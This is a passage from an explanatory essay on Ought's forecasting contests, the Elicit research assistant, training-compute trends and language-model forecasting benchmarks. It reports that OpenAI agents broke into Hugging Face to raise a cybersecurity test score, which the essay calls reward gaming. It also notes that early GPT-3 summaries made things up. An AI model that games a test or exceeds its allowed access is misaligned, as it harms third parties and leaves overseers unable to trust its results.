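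The people closest to the population Shah had in mind work at the leading AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. But the signatories were self-selected, and wanting the means to slow down is a weaker position than believing that nobody should build superintelligent AGI before solving a particular problem.

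Something like the warning shot in Shah's model has also happened. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and that it might have to pace AI development. If this case of reward gaming counts as the first significant warning shot, Shah's reasoning in 2020 would put agreement between 2027 and 2036.

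Shah chose the question partly because he expected governments to defer to prestigious researchers. So far, the US government doesn't seem to defer to them much. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the Trump administration as treating a slowdown as a threat in itself, because China would not pause.

If understanding was still as patchy in 2025 as Field's results suggest, most AGI researchers probably did not meet Shah's test in 2020. That favours Shah's posterior of 3% over Rachbach's estimate of 25%, though not decisively, because Field sampled a different group.

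### How large are training runs now?

Outsiders can estimate the computation used to train a model, which makes the question put to Shlegeris easier to follow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

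If the record still stood at 5 × 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, growing fivefold a year for three more years would multiply it by 125, to about 6 × 10²⁸. Fourfold annual growth would give about 3 × 10²⁸, and sixfold about 10²⁹. These figures assume a constant growth rate, and there are reasons to expect it to change.

One obstacle is that developers cannot keep lengthening their training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, and says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes two further obstacles. Most companies would have to spread a very large run over several data centres, which is less efficient, and for a time they could get similar gains more cheaply by improving models after their initial training.

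Physical capacity is nevertheless growing quickly. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected one Microsoft site to have capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, around eleven times the capacity of the largest site in late 2025. Companies may use that capacity for many smaller experiments instead of one enormous run.

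The 2020 forecasters' median of 12.3 can't be scored against the actual compute record when the decade ends unless someone recovers its unit. A later Metaculus question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), does state its unit. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so Grok 4's training compute was about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days.

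## How did Ought get from forecasting contests to a research assistant?

Both contests relied on human labour, which Ought thought too expensive for its eventual goal. In October 2020, Ought wrote that it hoped to make answering a question such as whether a project will launch on time as easy as looking up the weather. Most decisions depend on forecasts like this. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising is comparing two forecasts of its revenue, one with the advertisements and one without. Few organisations can afford trained forecasters for every such question, so Ought wanted machines to answer them.

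Nobody had a convincing way to train those machines. Language models such as GPT-3 learn by imitating human writing, and Ought doubted that imitation would take them far beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning had produced the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but it needs quick feedback, which long-range forecasts don't provide. Ought concluded that surpassing people would probably require combining one of these methods with an unproven one: factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Automating forecasts would therefore be a "proving ground" for safely delegating thinking to machines, as well as useful in itself.

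Ought planned to automate Elicit piece by piece. In 2020 users did nearly all the thinking, while the software stored their notes and drew their curves. Next, language models would look up base rates (how often similar things have happened), suggest subquestions and point out contradictory beliefs. They would also learn what each user meant by a phrase like "most likely above 50" and turn it into a distribution for the user to approve or reject. Eventually Elicit would propose the whole breakdown of a question and the user would only evaluate it. Ought expected that users could check parts of the reasoning even when they could not check all of it.

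Much depends on that expectation. Ought's film-review experiment had already given some reason to doubt it, because judges who saw one step at a time missed clues scattered through the text. Learning from users' approval also raises the same problem as Stuhlmüller's eye-surgery example, since Elicit might learn only what sounds convincing.

### Experiments with distributions

Ought had spent the summer finding out how people use forecasts. It made its *Delegate a forecast* offer in July to learn which predictions people would hand over, whether they would learn more from a distribution than from text, and whether a distribution could reveal disagreements that text hides. It also wanted to see what was lost in turning a natural question into a precise one. Staff set aside 10 to 15 hours in total, with a limit of one hour per question.

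One reader asked when OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software could use GPT-3, would have earned $100 million in total, assuming it ever did. Ought's forecaster broke the question into four:

1. Will OpenAI charge for the service? The forecaster gave this 94%.
2. When will it start? Probably in August or September 2020, after a two-month trial.
3. Will revenue ever reach $100 million? The forecaster gave this 90%, partly because the sum was tiny compared with industries the service might affect, such as journalism and gaming.
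4. If so, when? An article suggested that software-subscription companies took eight years to reach $100 million in annual revenue. The forecaster expected a much shorter wait, since the question was about total revenue.

The median was 17 April 2022. The two percentages were for an extra question the reader had suggested, whether the money would come at all. The forecaster based the date on the expected launch, one article about other companies, and an adjustment whose size they did not explain. In an hour, the forecaster had produced clear reasoning that the reader could challenge, but not much evidence.

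In another request, the owner of a business that taught people to overcome procrastination asked for a revenue forecast. The forecaster admitted feeling some pressure to be optimistic when judging someone's company in public. The owner wanted the expected value, which Elicit did not show. The expected value can be far higher than the median when a plan has a small chance of enormous success.

Ought then helped to organise a LessWrong thread, *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, in which fourteen people used Elicit to share distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive. Their combined forecast, weighted by the votes each comment received, had a median of June 2047. According to *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, the organisers published it mostly as a curiosity because people had interpreted the question in different ways.

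Ethan Perez, who had won the prediction prize in the Shah contest, estimated a 25% chance of reaching AGI by scaling and combining existing techniques. He multiplied the chances of three stages: 3/4 for human-level language, 2/3 for adding vision, and 1/2 for adding the ability to act. For the remaining 75%, he assumed that AGI needed fundamental breakthroughs, which could come at any time in the next century. Perez wanted an easy way to average his forecast with other people's. Ought gave him one and used it to combine his scaling scenario with another commenter's forecast, which moved his median from 2046 to 2040. Perez also suggested that everyone post one distribution from before they had seen the others and another from afterwards, which would have shown how much people learned from each other. These pairs were not collected in the thread, and nobody tried to predict anyone else's revised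 view.

### What did Ought gain from the LessWrong widget?

In November 2020 Ought and LessWrong launched a widget for putting yes-or-no questions inside posts and comments. Readers clicked on a scale to give a probability, and could hover over it to see who had predicted what. Ought hoped the widget would make readers consider whether they agreed and writers state their claims more precisely. Some users worried that seeing other people's answers first would influence their own, and a LessWrong developer soon wrote a setting to deal with this. The widget reached the Effective Altruism Forum in December, as *Forum update new features December 2020* (2020) records.

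The AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked what Ought was getting out of the widget. Elicit was supposed to learn from the reasoning behind forecasts, but the widget collected only probabilities, which Demski thought were of little use for that. Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, replied that a large collection of predictions would help other people answer new questions. If LessWrong users broke arguments into several linked predictions, Elicit might also learn to read a paragraph and suggest the next forecast. Byun added that it was mostly "a quick experiment" that both teams were excited about. Demski accepted the first reason and found the second more speculative. His objection was right about the widget itself, because a model can't learn the reasoning behind forecasts from probabilities alone.

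### From forecasts to papers

A month later Byun, posting as jungofthewon (2020), invited LessWrong users in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* to try features for the early stages of forecasters' work. A user could create an "action" by giving GPT-3 a few examples, without writing code, and Elicit would apply it to thousands of documents or datasets. The first actions could find think-tank publications, datasets and existing forecasting questions, or break a vague query into concrete subquestions.

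These features were built to support forecasting, but they remained after Ought dropped it. Byun and Stuhlmüller explained why in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. They had considered starting with literature review, but expected many others to build tools for it, so they chose forecasting. After some months they realised that people found it harder to do the research behind their beliefs than to turn those beliefs into probabilities. GPT-3 could help with research in general. On a form on Elicit's website, an overwhelming number of new users said they had come for help with literature reviews.

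Ought had given much the same explanation in August 2022, when someone asked why it had abandoned Ergo, its programming library for combining statistical models with human forecasts. The agreement matters because founders can easily make a change of direction look tidier in hindsight than it was. Ought's *Elicit* gives further reasons for choosing literature reviews: well-developed methods for them already existed, and researchers have to understand what is known before they can add to it.

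Stuhlmüller built the first version of the literature tool in a weekend. It answered questions such as how creatine affects cognition with a list of claims, many of them irrelevant. The team printed out bad results and hung them on the wall to motivate themselves to improve. In April 2022 Ought had a team of eight, and Elicit was its only project (Ought, 2022). By August about 10,000 people were using Elicit each month.

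The forecasting tools gradually disappeared. In December 2021, a LessWrong user reported that the page for creating the widget's questions was down, and neither Ought nor Elicit appears to have announced an end to the service.

### What remained of factored cognition?

Elicit kept the idea of splitting hard work into small steps that someone can inspect. In an essay written in 2022 and published by the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller describe a literature review as a chain of subtasks, including searching, summarising, classifying and extracting information. Ought trained language models to do each subtask separately and wrote software to join them. Smaller questions could be split the same way. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Elicit might eventually ask a model whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo. The model could answer with a confidence level and point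 to the relevant words.

Ought stopped using human workers, whom it had considered too expensive for large-scale use. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that the workers had always been stand-ins for models, and that Ought could have run the same experiments on models if good enough ones had existed in 2017.

Ought found it harder to keep the branching trees of questions. In early 2021 it built a feature that used GPT-3 to generate research questions and split each into subquestions, which could be split again. Byun recalled that it "didn't work" and was overwhelming to use. The notebooks that Elicit introduced in 2024 were its fourth attempt at such a tool. They let researchers add steps and follow up on results as they went, so the researchers decided where the work should branch.

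Ought still saw a safety benefit in working this way, because developers could train each part separately, use smaller models and verify that each part did its job, instead of training a whole system end to end to earn good ratings. A commenter objected that the parts might be misaligned, and that together they might very effectively pursue a goal people hadn't intended. Ought replied that small models with little memory have less room to hide knowledge, but conceded that it could not completely avoid end-to-end training.

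In Elicit's early summaries, GPT-3 sometimes made things up even when its only step was to answer a question from a paper's abstract. By 2022, further training had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, a rate Ought still called unacceptable. Staff could detect these errors by reading the abstract, but they had no similar way to check a forecast for 2040. The move to literature reviews therefore gave Ought a more manageable problem, but it took Elicit away from the questions that had made forecasting an attractive test case.

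### Elicit after Ought

In September 2023 Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Ought sold it the intellectual property, kept a stake in the company, and expected to do very little for the next few years. According to Ought (2023), three board members with no conflicts of interest, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision. They thought Elicit could raise money and grow more easily on its own, and that its profits might one day allow Ought to resume work. Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding and more than 200,000 monthly users.

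The company now advertises over 5 million researchers (not stated as a monthly figure) and a search covering 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* also promotes a research agent that gathers evidence and produces reports, tables and slides. The features it lists centre on scientific evidence, and it does not mention the old distribution builder. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes new tools for reusing an expert's research process across a team. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) announced in September that the agent can repeat research every day or week and give the user an update to review. This is close to the division of labour Ought planned in 2020, in which the machine would do most of the work and a person would evaluate it, though the work is now summarising studies.

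Users still have good reason to check Elicit's results. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evaluations of such tools, reports that a higher share of the papers Elicit returned were relevant than in the searches behind completed reviews, but that Elicit missed more of the papers those reviews had found. Repeating a search could also give different results. How accurately Elicit extracted data varied with the kind of information, and the wiki recommends human verification.

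### Can language models do the forecasting now?

Other developers have taken up the forecasting work that Ought left. Metaculus compared professional forecasters with teams of the best bots in four consecutive quarters, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals won every time, although one of the differences was small enough to be due to chance. They still led individual bots in May 2026. In that spring's Metaculus Cup, one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but this is weak evidence that it was close to expert level, because it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

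Humans were also ahead in October 2025 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The best model scored 0.101, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. From the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A simple projection from Metaculus's results gave June 2027. Models have improved since these comparisons, so the human lead may already have disappeared.

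Ought's view that research was the bottleneck has held up fairly well. In a survey of 39 bot makers, bots that used more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), though more capable developers may simply have added more sources. Ought's worry about slow feedback was only partly right. Developers now get quick feedback by training models on past questions with known answers, but they have to make sure the model has not already seen the answers. Success on questions that resolve within months also may not carry over to questions about 2100.

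Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a language model can predict what a named expert would conclude after considering new arguments. Metaculus has tried something related with a crowd, adjusting GPT-4.1's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to the combined forecast of Metaculus users. The new instructions did this better than the old ones but scored worse against actual outcomes, averaging 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the old ones. Metaculus has not established why. Some of the crowd's forecasts may have been out of date, so the new instructions may have brought the model closer to opinions that the crowd would have revised.
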